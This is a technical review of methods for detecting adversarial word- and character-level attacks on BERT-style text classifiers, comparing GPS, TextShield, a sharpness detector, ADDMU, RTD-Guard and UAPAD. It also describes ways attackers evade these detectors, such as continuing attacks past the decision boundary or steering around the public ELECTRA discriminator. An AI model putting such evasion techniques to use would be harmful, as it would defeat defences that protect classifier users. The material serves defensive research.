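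GPS replaces each of the 20 most important words in turn with the mask token, a placeholder that the model knows from its training. It recomputes the text's vector, $\tilde e_k$, each time. The shift is the cosine distance between the two vectors:

$$s_k = 1 - \frac{e(T)\cdot \tilde e_k}{\lVert e(T)\rVert\,\lVert \tilde e_k\rVert}.$$

Tuck and Verma illustrate this with the sentence "The film was severely awful", in which an attack replaces "awful" with "terrible". Masking "terrible" shifts the vector by 0.028, while masking "awful" in the original shifts it by 0.014. In the altered sentence, masking "film" shifts it by 0.010 and masking "severely" by 0.012.

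The last step is a BiLSTM, a small network that processes a sequence forwards and backwards. Its input is each word's shift and importance score, in text order, with zeros for words outside the top 20. It has 257,154 parameters, compared with 125 million in RoBERTa, and needs labelled attack examples for training. Unlike WDR, GPS also needs access to the target classifier's gradients and internal vectors.

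The method works with fewer than 20 masked words. On BERT-Attack examples against RoBERTa, masking five words achieved over 98% of the F1 score achieved by masking 50.

### Attacked texts shift about twice as far

Averaged over all their experiments, Tuck and Verma found a mean shift of 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for clean ones. The ratio between the two averaged 1.93 when they used the gradient to choose which words to mask, and was still 1.88 when they chose the words at random.

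The random result fits poorly with part of the paper's explanation, which is that altered words are disproportionately sensitive compared with words that matter naturally. The attack will have left most of 20 random words in a 160-word film review unchanged, yet masking them still moved the vector nearly twice as far as in a clean text. The instability seems to affect the whole text, not just the altered words. WDR's example showed something similar, since removing the untouched word "absolutely" also sharply reduced the classifier's lead.

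Random words make a much worse detector, though. On AG News, accuracy was 9 to 13 points lower with random words than with the gradient ranking. One reason could be that the gradient finds the altered words, but the importance scores also contain a second clue. In a two-class task, let $m$ be the predicted label's lead in logits. Then $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and

$$\nabla \ell = -(1-p)\,\nabla m.$$

The factor $1-p$ is 0.01 if the classifier is 99% confident and 0.40 if it is 60% confident. Other things equal, the importance scores would be forty times as large in the second case, so the BiLSTM can use them to infer the classifier's confidence. The random version gives every chosen word an importance of 1, which removes this information about confidence as well as the better choice of words. Choosing words by gradient but withholding the scores from the BiLSTM would separate the two effects.

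There is some evidence that finding the altered words helps detect attacks. Tuck and Verma compared four ways of ranking words and checked whether the rankings that placed altered words nearer the top also gave more accurate detectors. The rank correlation was 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler, but −0.10 for DeepWordBug. On IMDB, even random masking detected DeepWordBug with 94% accuracy for RoBERTa and 93% for DeBERTa (a larger relative of BERT that handles a word's content and position separately), so detecting these misspelled reviews doesn't depend on masking the altered words.

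### Two rival detectors

Tuck and Verma compared GPS with two detectors from 2023, which use related evidence.

*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses saliency alone, measuring in four ways how strongly each word influences the predicted label. The simplest measure is the gradient of that label's probability with respect to the word's vector. Of its three variations, one keeps only the positive gradients, another uses a neutral reference input, and the last adds up gradients along a path from an all-zero vector to the word's real one. Each of the four sets of scores goes to its own LSTM, and a small final network combines the results. TextShield also tries to repair a flagged text by replacing the most influential words with common synonyms.

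Shen and colleagues tested the detector on an attack left out of its training. On AG News with BERT as the target, F1 ranged from 0.899 for IGA to 0.951 for TextFooler. This is a fairly mild test of transfer, because all four attacks swap words. One of them, an older genetic attack, closely resembles IGA, so when either was left out, the detector still trained on the other.

The sharpness detector has no network to train. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, make small changes to a text's input vectors $x_0$ and look for the change that makes the predicted label $\hat y$ least probable:

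$$\max_{\lVert x-x_0\rVert\le\epsilon} \ell(x,\hat y).$$

The detector flags a text if the loss can rise steeply within the small radius $\epsilon$. Training has pushed clean texts well inside their class, so small changes usually have little effect on them, while attacked texts tend to lie just across the boundary. The search works on vectors, so the changes needn't correspond to real words.

The search may get closer to the maximum for one text than for another, which would make their scores hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues therefore shrink the steps as the search converges and stop it at the same estimated distance from the maximum for every text. Without this adjustment, accuracy on BERT-Attack examples from AG News fell from 96.3% to 87.6%. They use attacked texts only to choose the threshold and a few settings.

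### Accuracy on AG News

Tuck and Verma attacked RoBERTa and DeBERTa on AG News, IMDB and Yelp with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which gives 18 combinations. For each, they prepared 5,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, split evenly between clean and adversarial. They kept only successful attacks.

Their BERT-Attack is a simplified version that replaces whole words. When a word is split into fragments, the original can try every combination of 48 substitutes per fragment, which is more than five million for a word of four fragments.

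The table gives accuracy on AG News. The detectors have already had examples of the same attack, and guessing gives 50%.

| Target classifier | Attack | GPS | GPS, random words | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | BERT-Attack | 84.5% | 71.7% | 84.6% | 83.7% |
| RoBERTa | TextFooler | 88.7% | 77.5% | 89.3% | 87.4% |
| RoBERTa | DeepWordBug | 89.5% | 78.1% | 88.3% | 86.0% |
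| DeBERTa | BERT-Attack | 83.9% | 72.9% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| DeBERTa | TextFooler | 88.4% | 79.8% | 88.3% | 83.2% |
| DeBERTa | DeepWordBug | 89.7% | 78.2% | 87.8% | 81.2% |

GPS and TextShield are within two points of each other in every row, which is about the margin of error for 1,000 texts. So on AG News, measuring the shift adds little beyond saliency. GPS beat TextShield by more on IMDB, especially on DeepWordBug examples, where it was 14 to 19 points more accurate.

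The paper's abstract reports over 85% accuracy for GPS across its datasets, attacks and models. The average over the 18 combinations is 88.5%, but five of them are below 85%. The lowest is 75.5%, for BERT-Attack against DeBERTa on IMDB.

These comparisons also depend on who ran the rival detectors. Tuck and Verma had to reimplement TextShield because its code wasn't available. Their results for the sharpness detector also differ from the original ones. For BERT-Attack against RoBERTa, Zheng and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.1% on AG News and 81.3% on IMDB, while Tuck and Verma got 83.7% and 87.3%. These gaps are larger than most of the differences between the detectors in the table.

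### Six transfers between attacks

Tuck and Verma tested transfer by training a detector on one attack and testing it on another, using texts from Yelp and IMDB but not AG News. They compare each transfer score with the detector's score on its own training attack, which can be misleading when one attack is easier to detect than the other. GPS trained on TextFooler has an F1 of 0.904 on TextFooler and 0.915 on DeepWordBug, because DeepWordBug is easier for GPS to detect. GPS trained on DeepWordBug scores 0.943 on that attack, so training on TextFooler instead lowers F1 by 0.028.

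Each change in the table uses this second comparison, so it is the difference from the score of the same kind of detector trained on the tested attack. For GPS, those reference scores are 0.904 on TextFooler, 0.844 on BERT-Attack and 0.943 on DeepWordBug.

| Training attack | Tested attack | GPS | Change | TextShield | Change | Sharpness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 0.839 | −0.005 | 0.794 | −0.013 | 0.839 | 0.000 |
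| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 0.875 | −0.029 | 0.855 | +0.014 | 0.829 | 0.000 |
| TextFooler | DeepWordBug | 0.915 | −0.028 | 0.799 | −0.032 | 0.836 | +0.001 |
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.875 | −0.029 | 0.816 | −0.025 | 0.829 | 0.000 |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 0.862 | −0.081 | 0.815 | −0.016 | 0.836 | +0.001 |
| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 0.649 | −0.195 | 0.729 | −0.078 | 0.839 | 0.000 |

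GPS transfers well between the two word-level attacks, and between TextFooler and DeepWordBug in both directions. The scores match the earlier results for RoBERTa, so each test probably used about 2,000 texts. That would give a margin of error of around 0.015, so the smallest losses could be due to chance.

The failure on BERT-Attack is clear, although its F1 exaggerates it. In a balanced test, a rule that flags every text has an F1 of 0.667, slightly more than GPS's 0.649, but GPS is certainly more useful than that rule. If $R$ is the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, then in a balanced test

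$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R+F}.$$

If the detector trained on DeepWordBug flagged 5% of clean texts, its recall would be about 94% on DeepWordBug and 50% on BERT-Attack, a word-level attack, where it would still be about 73% accurate. As with AdvNet, a badly placed threshold may be part of the problem, and the AUC would show whether it is.

The sharpness detector's scores depend almost entirely on which attack it is tested on. The attack used to tune it made practically no difference, since attack examples only set a threshold and a few search settings. The threshold transfers much less well between source datasets. A threshold chosen on IMDB gave an F1 of 0.765 on Yelp, compared with 0.913 for one chosen on Yelp, and the reverse transfer lowered F1 by 0.131. GPS lost less than 0.03 in both directions. When the target classifier changed, the sharpness detector lost 0.06 to 0.08 and GPS at most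 0.025.

In TextShield's appendix, Shen and colleagues also tested word-to-character transfer by running the detector on an attack that replaces letters with look-alikes (VIPER in TCAB). On AG News, the detector's F1 was 0.849, compared with an average of 0.925 for the four word-level attacks, and the results on IMDB and Yelp were similar. They describe the set-up as similar to that of their main experiments, so the detector was presumably trained only on word-level attacks. They report no score for a detector trained on look-alike letters, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to poor transfer and how much to a harder attack.

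### Does transfer fail from weaker to stronger attacks?

Tuck and Verma attribute GPS's one large failure to the strength of the attacks. They call DeepWordBug the weakest of the three and argue that transfer from a weaker attack to a stronger one is inherently limited. Their evidence is a table of detection accuracies, so "weak" here means easy to detect. In the transfer data, GPS detected DeepWordBug most accurately and BERT-Attack least accurately, with TextFooler in between.

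If this were right, GPS should lose more in transfers to a stronger attack than in transfers to a weaker one. It lost 0.029, 0.005 and 0.195 in transfers to stronger attacks, and 0.028, 0.029 and 0.081 in transfers to weaker ones. Only the 0.195 fits. The smallest loss of the six, 0.005, came in the transfer from TextFooler to the stronger BERT-Attack. The second largest, 0.081, came in the transfer from BERT-Attack to the weaker DeepWordBug.

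TextShield's results fit a little better, with an average loss of 0.039 when transferring to stronger attacks and 0.011 when transferring to weaker ones. Most of that difference again comes from one transfer, from DeepWordBug to BERT-Attack.

An attack's strength in this sense can also vary between studies. The LAROUSSE detector was much worse at detecting DeepWordBug than TextFooler, which reverses GPS's order. An attack that fools the classifier more often is also not necessarily harder to detect. In Shen and colleagues' experiments on AG News, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 45.5%, compared with 58.5 to 68.0% for the other three attacks, but TextShield detected TextFooler best.

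A better explanation may be how similar the attacks' traces are. GPS lost the most performance when transferring between DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack, in both directions, and little when transferring between TextFooler and either of them. The difference between word-level and character-level attacks can't explain this on its own, because TextFooler replaces words, as BERT-Attack does.

TextFooler and DeepWordBug may both produce words that the model has to split into fragments. The model usually splits DeepWordBug's misspellings, and it is more likely to split TextFooler's rare words than BERT-Attack's more common ones. Splitting affects both of GPS's measurements. The importance score is a sum over fragments, so a word in four fragments tends to score higher than a word in one. Masking the four-fragment word also removes four vectors from the average and adds only one, which would tend to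 produce a larger shift.

A detector trained on DeepWordBug could rely heavily on these effects and then miss BERT-Attack's unsplit words. One trained on TextFooler, which uses both rare and common words, would learn to recognise both. TextShield scores each fragment separately and masks nothing, which may be why it lost only 0.078 in the same test.

This explanation is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test. Dividing each importance score by the number of fragments would remove one of the two effects. Comparing altered words with unaltered words that split into the same number of fragments would show how much of the shift is due to the attack. If the explanation is right, GPS should also miss DeepWordBug examples most often when they contain few split words.

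### The average and the worst case

GPS and the sharpness detector have nearly the same average F1 over the six transfers (0.836 and 0.835), but GPS's lowest score is 0.649, while the sharpness detector's is 0.829. An attacker who could choose the attack would therefore find GPS much easier to evade.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, give formal definitions of both summaries. Let $P(D,a)$ be the performance of a system $D$ under attack $a$, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of all attacks on text. Then

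$$\mathrm{Gen}(D) = \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} P(D,a), \qquad \mathrm{Acc}(D) = \mathbb{E}_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\,P(D,a).$$

They call the minimum "generalizability" and the expected value "accuracy". Their systems classify hate speech, rumours and extremist posts, but the definitions also work for detectors of altered text. They argue that the minimum matters because an attacker can look for a system's particular weakness and build an attack around it.

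Across four attacks, altered texts fooled two of their strengthened rumour classifiers about 22% of the time on average, but the most effective attack against each fooled one classifier 31.9% of the time and the other 27.0%.

The next table gives both summaries for each detector in Tuck and Verma's transfer tests. It includes the attack used for training, because a detector in use will also face attacks it was trained on. The average weights all three attacks equally by convention, although attackers may not use them equally often.

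| Detector | Training attack | Average F1 | Lowest F1 | Hardest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | TextFooler | 0.886 | 0.839 | BERT-Attack |
| GPS | BERT-Attack | 0.860 | 0.844 | BERT-Attack |
| GPS | DeepWordBug | 0.822 | 0.649 | BERT-Attack |
| TextShield | TextFooler | 0.811 | 0.794 | BERT-Attack |
| TextShield | BERT-Attack | 0.826 | 0.807 | BERT-Attack |
| TextShield | DeepWordBug | 0.792 | 0.729 | BERT-Attack |
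| Sharpness | Any of the three | 0.834–0.835 | 0.829 | TextFooler |

GPS has both the highest and the lowest worst-case scores in the table, depending on which attack it was trained on. When trained on TextFooler or BERT-Attack, it does at least as well as the sharpness detector even on its hardest attack. Its lowest worst-case score comes from training on DeepWordBug. A defender who also tested it only on DeepWordBug would have missed this weakness, because its F1 there is 0.943, the highest of all the same-attack scores.

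Tuck and Verma also trained GPS on all three attacks together, separately for Yelp and IMDB. The F1 averaged 0.893 over the two datasets, compared with 0.897 for three specialised detectors, each tested on the attack it was trained on. Combining attacks therefore seems to lower F1 very little, though finding the combined detector's worst case would require a separate score for each attack.

Testing a detector on three attacks can overstate its worst-case performance but not understate it, because an untested attack may be harder to detect. Zheng and colleagues tested their sharpness detector on AG News with BERT as the target and got an AUC of at least 0.984 for PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. Adding TF-adjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler, lowers the minimum AUC to 0.728, but the average only to 0.922.

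That figure may not be comparable with the other three. RDE had an AUC of 0.670 on the same TF-adjusted examples, although it had caught nearly all the TF-adjusted examples in the 2022 benchmark. Zheng and colleagues describe a test set with 2,000 adversarial examples, far more than the few hundred successful attacks that TF-adjusted produces on the AG News test set. Some of their TF-adjusted texts may therefore be attacks that failed to change BERT's prediction.

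## Examples far from the decision boundary, which standard datasets leave out

All three attacks in Tuck and Verma's transfer tests stop as soon as the predicted label changes. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) instead let four familiar attacks run until the target classifier gave the wrong label a high probability. On AG News with BERT as the target, this cut average recall from 91% to 67% for RDE, the density-based detector from the 2022 benchmark, and from 98% to 89% for their own detector, ADDMU.

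### Why confidence gives ordinary attacks away

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of points where its two most probable labels are equally likely. Zheng and colleagues point out that clean texts usually lie far from it, while ordinary attacks stop just across it.

Suppose that BERT gives these probabilities for World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology, in that order:

$$p_{\text{clean}} = (0.01,\ 0.00,\ 0.97,\ 0.02), \qquad p_{\text{attacked}} = (0.01,\ 0.01,\ 0.44,\ 0.54).$$

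The two highest probabilities are 0.95 apart for the clean text and 0.10 apart for the attacked one. A rule that flags every text whose highest probability is below 0.9 gets both right without using the wording. A detector trained on thousands of such examples may learn this rule because it is simple and works on nearly all of them, and someone who tunes a threshold on them may arrive at a similar one. The rule would miss an attacked text with a probability of 0.95 for the wrong label, and it would flag a clean story that falls between two topics, such as one about a software company's profits.

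Yin and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, which uses only the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted label. On AG News with BERT, at a false positive rate of 10%, it caught 95.2% of TextFooler examples and 96.0% of BAE examples. RDE caught 96.0% and 96.4%, so its far more elaborate calculation added almost nothing. On SST-2 examples from Pruthi's attack, the confidence rule caught 53.2% and RDE 41.4%. Yin and colleagues also found that the examples RDE caught tended to have a smaller gap between the two highest probabilities than the ones it missed.

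Later detectors also assume that attacked texts lie closer to the boundary, including those in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) and *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*. Both papers, like that of Zheng and colleagues, test their detectors on standard attacks.

### The same attacks with a later stopping point

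A far-boundary example meets all the usual conditions for a successful attack and one more:

$$p\big(\mathcal{F}(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) \mid x_{\mathrm{adv}}\big) \geq \epsilon.$$

The classifier must give its wrong label a probability of at least $\epsilon$. Yin and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 0.9 for AG News, SST-2 and Yelp and at 0.7 for SNLI, so that the classifier's average confidence would be about the same on attacked texts as on clean ones. They used two word-level attacks, TextFooler and BAE, and two character-level ones, Pruthi's attack and TextBugger. They attacked TextAttack's ready-made BERT models and, for AG News and SST-2, also its RoBERTa models.

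These examples are missing from standard datasets because of a software default, and they aren't always hard to make. On AG News, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell only from 81.4% to 77.4% under the stricter goal, and the average number of queries rose from 334 to 366. The BAE and Pruthi attacks, which had few successes to begin with, lost about a third of them.

The texts don't seem to get much worse either. Crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 how well the changes preserved the meaning, using 50 examples from each of three attacks. The average rating fell from 3.96 to 3.90 on SST-2 and from 4.11 to 4.08 on Yelp. Yin and colleagues didn't collect ratings for AG News, but they print some examples. In an item about Spike TV's "Video Game Awards", both attacks replaced a single word. The ordinary attack changed "Video" to "tv" and reached a confidence of 57%, while the far-boundary attack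 changed "Game" to "play" and reached 90%. Another item reports that Cisco plans to invest $12 million in a Tokyo research centre over five years. The far-boundary attack made three replacements and reached 95%, but one of them changed the five years to five decades, which makes the item factually wrong even though its topic is the same.

### How much the detectors lose

The table gives recall on AG News with BERT as the target, at a false positive rate of 10%. Each cell shows the result for ordinary examples, then for far-boundary ones.

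| Detector | TextFooler | BAE | Pruthi | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rule | 95.2% → 82.0% | 96.0% → 79.2% | 75.7% → 49.4% | 95.6% → 81.1% |
| RDE | 96.0% → 71.9% | 96.4% → 68.8% | 77.4% → 59.5% | 96.1% → 68.9% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 76.1% → 83.3% | 30.9% → 45.5% | 31.0% → 27.8% | 74.0% → 82.9% |
| FGWS | 83.0% → 84.8% | 64.7% → 72.6% | – | – |
| ADDMU | 99.2% → 97.5% | 96.4% → 83.7% | 96.7% → 80.4% | 99.0% → 94.2% |

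RDE lost 18 to 28 points. The two detectors that look at wording mostly gained, probably because a longer search leaves more odd words behind. The far-boundary figures for BAE and Pruthi's attack come from only 202 and 158 adversarial examples, so their margins of error are roughly five to eight points.

The losses were less consistent on other source datasets. With TextFooler, RDE's recall fell from 62.9% to 31.9% on SST-2 and from 72.0% to 31.5% on Yelp, but only from 46.3% to 43.1% on SNLI. With BAE on Yelp, recall rose by about one percentage point.

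Yin and colleagues write that existing detectors do worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples, which is wrong. They compare F1 scores with 50, but a detector that flags 10% of all texts at random has a recall of 10% and, in a balanced test, an F1 of

$$\frac{2(0.1)}{1+0.1+0.1} \approx 0.17.$$

RDE's F1 of 0.45 for TextFooler on SST-2 is far above chance, and its AUC was 0.815. The confidence rule came close to chance at this threshold in one test, where it caught 10.2% of the far-boundary examples from Pruthi's attack on SNLI.

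The confidence rule's results on AG News point to a more serious problem with the test. All the far-boundary examples there have a confidence of at least 90%, yet the rule still caught 82.0% of those from TextFooler, with an AUC of 0.915, so most clean AG News texts must have even higher confidence. Matching the average confidence of the two groups doesn't match their distributions, because a few low-confidence clean texts can pull the clean average down, while the attacked texts probably cluster just above 90%, where the search stops. The new stopping rule therefore only partly removes the shortcut, which now works at a different confidence level. A stricter test would pair each attacked text with a clean text of equal confidence. The confidence rule would then have an AUC of 0.5, and a detector could only do better by using other evidence.

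When the target was RoBERTa, the shortcut was much less useful at the 10% setting. On TextFooler examples from AG News, the confidence rule's recall fell from 93.5% to 30.5%, RDE's from 90.6% to 57.0%, and ADDMU's from 98.8% to 88.6%.

### How ADDMU combines two kinds of uncertainty

ADDMU is based on the idea that a classifier can assign a label a probability of 95% and still change its prediction after a small perturbation. It perturbs the text first, then the classifier.

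For data uncertainty, ADDMU makes 100 copies of the text and hides random tokens in each. It hides 10% of the tokens on average in the first 25 copies, and 20, 30 and 40% in the other three groups of 25. With $y$ for the label predicted for the complete text and $x_i$ for the copies, the score is

$$DU(x) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\big(1-p_y(x_i)\big).$$

In the Cisco item, if each of the three replacements is one token, about 55% of the copies will lose at least one of them. The wrong label should then become less probable in many copies. WDR also hides words, but only one at a time, and when the wrong label has a wide lead, removing one word may not bring the correct label back. ADDMU hides several at once. (Yin and colleagues didn't test WDR.)

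Model uncertainty uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off after training. ADDMU leaves it on, runs the text $N = 10$ times with 20% of the units off, and measures how much the probabilities vary:

$$MU(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(p_{kj}-\bar p_k)^2.$$

Here $K$ is the number of labels, $p_{kj}$ the probability of label $k$ in run $j$, and $\bar p_k$ its mean over the runs.

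The two scores have different scales, so ADDMU converts each into a p-value, the share of clean training texts that score at least as high. It then combines the p-values $q_m$ and $q_d$ by Fisher's method, which in effect multiplies them. For a clean text, if the two are independent, the quantity

$$-2(\ln q_m + \ln q_d)$$

follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. For example, p-values of 0.05 and 0.04 give a combined p-value of about 0.014, while 0.05 and 0.60 give 0.135. The two uncertainties are probably not independent, since both tend to be high near the boundary. This matters little in practice, because the detector needs only the ranking and a threshold that lets 90% of clean texts through.

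### What ADDMU's results depend on

Yin and colleagues report that, across all datasets and attacks, ADDMU's AUC was 3.6 points higher than that of earlier methods on ordinary examples and 6.0 points higher on far-boundary ones. On AG News, data uncertainty, which is measured by hiding words, caught 97.2% of the far-boundary TextFooler examples by itself, compared with 90.7% for model uncertainty alone and 97.5% for both together. Averaging RDE's score over masked copies in the same way raised its recall on these examples from 71.9% to 90.8%, but lowered its recall on BAE's. On SNLI, adding data uncertainty to model uncertainty reduced the share of far-boundary TextFooler examples caught from 60.2% to 53.6%.

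Yin and colleagues call ADDMU unsupervised, but they tuned its settings on 100 attacked texts from each dataset. This gave it some help that RDE lacked, because RDE kept the settings from its original paper. They don't say which attacks produced the tuning texts. ADDMU is also slow. For BERT, they averaged model uncertainty over ten masked copies, which probably brings the total to about 200 classifier runs per text, over four times as many as WDR needs for a typical AG News item.

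Its recall was still low on short film reviews, at 45.9% for ordinary BAE examples from SST-2. Yin and colleagues suspected that many of these attacks had changed the correct label, and asked crowd workers to label the texts again. The workers chose the opposite sentiment for 59.7% of the examples that ADDMU missed, but for only 13.6% of those it caught. In one missed example, BAE had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". If these shares apply to the whole test set, leaving out the relabelled texts would raise recall to

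$$\frac{0.459 \times 0.864}{0.459 \times 0.864 + 0.541 \times 0.403} \approx 65\%.$$

This supports the suspicion that invalid examples make detectors look worse than they are, at least those that flag uncertain predictions. But these detectors would still miss a third of the valid examples.

### Old examples against a changed attack

Yoo and colleagues had already noticed that RDE was weaker against attacks that continue past the boundary. On IMDB, with BERT as the target, its AUC fell from 97.7 to 94.7 (out of 100). They then briefly trained BERT further on 80 ordinary attacks collected earlier, so that it gave uncertain predictions for them. This moved the attacks' vectors away from those of clean texts, and RDE's AUC against the stronger attack rose to 95.6.

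The old examples therefore recovered 0.9 of the 3.0 lost points, although none of them came from the stronger version. An attack that runs longer still draws its replacements from the same source, so its earlier output carries some information about its later output. A dataset is therefore still worth keeping after attackers change their stopping rule.

Matching the training examples to the attack still matters, however. In a related experiment on SST-2, Yin and colleagues retrained the target classifier itself on TextFooler examples. Far-boundary TextFooler then succeeded 82.3% of the time against a classifier retrained on ordinary examples and 77.1% against one retrained on far-boundary examples. Ordinary TextFooler succeeded 87.2% of the time against the first classifier and 90.2% against the second.

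The test of RDE is too small to support much more than this. It used one source dataset of long reviews, on which RDE is unusually accurate, and the 80 examples came from the same method as the stronger attack. It can't show whether TextFooler examples would help against a character-level attack, or whether the repair would last once attackers adapted to it. AUC can also greatly understate the damage at a fixed threshold. On far-boundary TextFooler examples from AG News, RDE's AUC fell by only 4.5 points, but its recall fell by 24.

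Attackers may also target the detector itself. In 2025, Rusert found that altered texts can trigger detectors even when the classifier still labels them correctly. These texts lowered detection accuracy by 20 to 71 points.

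## RTD-Guard and UAPAD, detectors built without attack examples

Training a detector on attacked texts is worthwhile only if it beats detectors built without them. RDE and LAROUSSE learn from clean texts alone. Two other detectors don't even require the target classifier's training texts: RTD-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues released in March 2026, and UAPAD, which Gao and colleagues published in 2023. On AG News, RTD-Guard caught more attacks than WDR, which trains on attack examples, and UAPAD roughly matched WDR. These results cover only word-level attacks.

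### How RTD-Guard finds replaced words

RTD-Guard reuses a model that its developers trained for another purpose. *ELECTRA* (2020) introduced replaced-token detection, a way of pre-training a language model on unlabelled text. The training program blanks out about 15% of the tokens (words or word fragments), and a small BERT-like model, the generator, fills the gaps with plausible guesses. A second model, the discriminator, then estimates for every token the probability $D_i$ that it is a replacement. With $r_i = 1$ for replaced tokens and 0 for the rest, training reduces

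$$-\sum_i \big[r_i\log D_i + (1-r_i)\log(1-D_i)\big].$$

If the generator's guess matches the original word, the word is labeled as original. Developers usually discard the generator and fine-tune the discriminator for another task. Zhu and colleagues use the large public discriminator unchanged.

A word-level attack also swaps words for plausible alternatives, so the discriminator should give the attack's substitutes a high probability of being replacements. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, BERT correctly labels an AG News item about an email scam as Science/Technology with 97% confidence. After an attack changes "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", BERT predicts World with 54% confidence.

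RTD-Guard first runs the altered text through the discriminator. It then masks the five tokens with the highest replacement probabilities. Here they include "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", as well as an untouched "chief" in the headline. Next it queries BERT twice, with the text as received and with the masked version. Let $c$ be the label that BERT predicts for the text $x$ as received, and $x^m$ the masked version. The score is

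$$S = \big(f_c(x) - f_c(x^m)\big)^2.$$

RTD-Guard flags the text if $S$ exceeds 0.09, meaning the label's probability changed by more than 0.3. In the example, BERT gives the masked text a 0.96 probability of Science/Technology, so the probability of World drops from 0.54 to at most 0.04, and $S$ is at least 0.25.

The discriminator doesn't have to find every replacement. In an item about Olympic cycling, the attack changed eleven words, and masking five tokens restored the correct label with 98% confidence. Masking irrelevant tokens may also do little harm. In another item, two of the five masks covered the "#" and ";" in "#39;", leftover code for an apostrophe, and the classifier still returned the correct label.

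GradMask, an earlier detector, makes the same comparison but hides the words with the largest gradients, which the prediction depends on most. In a clean text, these words often carry the topic, so hiding several of them can change the prediction and cause a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues found that GradMask's F1 fell as it masked more words, while RTD-Guard's stayed stable or rose. They explain that the least natural tokens in a clean text tend to be names and rare words, which matter less to its meaning. This seems more convincing for reviews than for news, where a name can be enough to identify the topic.

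### RTD-Guard's results

Zhu and colleagues used the 2022 benchmark's attacks on BERT, covering all four attack methods and three of the source datasets (AG News, IMDB and Yelp). The table gives recall on AG News at a 10% false positive rate.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 69.5% | 66.2% | 23.0% | 31.4% |
| Plain Gaussian | 78.3% | 71.6% | 68.3% | 73.5% |
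| FGWS | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| RDE | 95.8% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 92.2% |
| GradMask | 95.4% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| WDR | 96.5% | 94.2% | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |

RTD-Guard's AUC on these attacks ranged from 0.975 to 0.984. Across the three datasets, it had the best or joint best scores in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and dataset. The exception was TF-adjusted on IMDB, where it caught 96.3% and RDE caught 98.7%.

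RTD-Guard's biggest lead over WDR is on BAE, which creates its replacements in almost the same way as ELECTRA's generator. So although RTD-Guard needs no collected attacks, its discriminator has already trained on a huge number of replacements much like BAE's. Those replacements didn't have to fool a classifier, though.

The size of the discriminator also matters. The large version has 335 million parameters, about three times as many as the BERT classifier it protects. With the smallest version, which has 14 million, recall on BAE fell to 90.9%, and WDR did slightly better on three of the four attacks. Recall depends less on how the detector changes the suspicious tokens. It was at least 95.2% on every AG News attack whether the detector deleted them, replaced them with the unknown-word token or filled them with new guesses.

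RTD-Guard is also fast. It checked 2,444 AG News texts in 35 seconds, compared with 384 for WDR.

The most notable omission is SST-2, a dataset of short sentences on which RDE did poorly. Masking five tokens would remove almost a third of a typical 16-word sentence, which could easily change the prediction on clean text.

### Where RTD-Guard should fail

Zhu and colleagues didn't test character edits or whole-sentence rewrites. They argue that spell-checkers can easily filter out many misspellings, and that sentence-level attacks rarely succeed and preserve meaning poorly.

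Misspellings would probably weaken RTD-Guard but not defeat it. The discriminator may well flag the fragments of a misspelled word, but each fragment uses up one of the five masks, so an attack that misspelled many words could leave most of its changes unmasked. The nearest evidence is from similar detectors in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*. On AG News with BERT as the target, GradMask had an F1 of 95.5 for PWWS and 96.9 for TextFooler, but 90.7 for TextBugger and 90.3 for DeepWordBug, which both edit letters. MLMD, which fills each gap with RoBERTa's suggestions, fell only to 95.0 and 94.0 on those two attacks.

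Attacks that continue past the decision boundary are also untested. If the wrong label scores far above the others, masking five tokens may not be enough.

An attacker could also run the public discriminator and avoid any replacement it marks. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) built a similar constraint in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*. They found that people and machines could easily recognise most adversarial examples as unnatural, so they used an anomaly detector to make existing attacks produce more natural ones. They also combined the detector with random changes to the text to defend against unknown attacks. Running RTD-Guard on their more natural examples would show how much it depends on unnatural replacements.

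The one limitation that Zhu and colleagues discuss is language. RTD-Guard needs a discriminator trained on the language of the text.

### How UAPAD pushes a text towards the boundary

UAPAD uses a universal adversarial perturbation, a single vector that changes a classifier's prediction for most texts when added to their input vectors. The vector depends on the classifier, whereas an attack like TextFooler has to find different changes for every text.

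Gao and colleagues compute the vector without the classifier's training data. They start with texts from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs unrelated to news topics or film reviews, and adjust the texts' input vectors until the classifier is more than 85% confident in its prediction. They then search for one perturbation $\delta$ of fixed length that raises the classifier's overall loss on these inputs. They stop when adding $\delta$ makes the classifier assign the same label to most of them.

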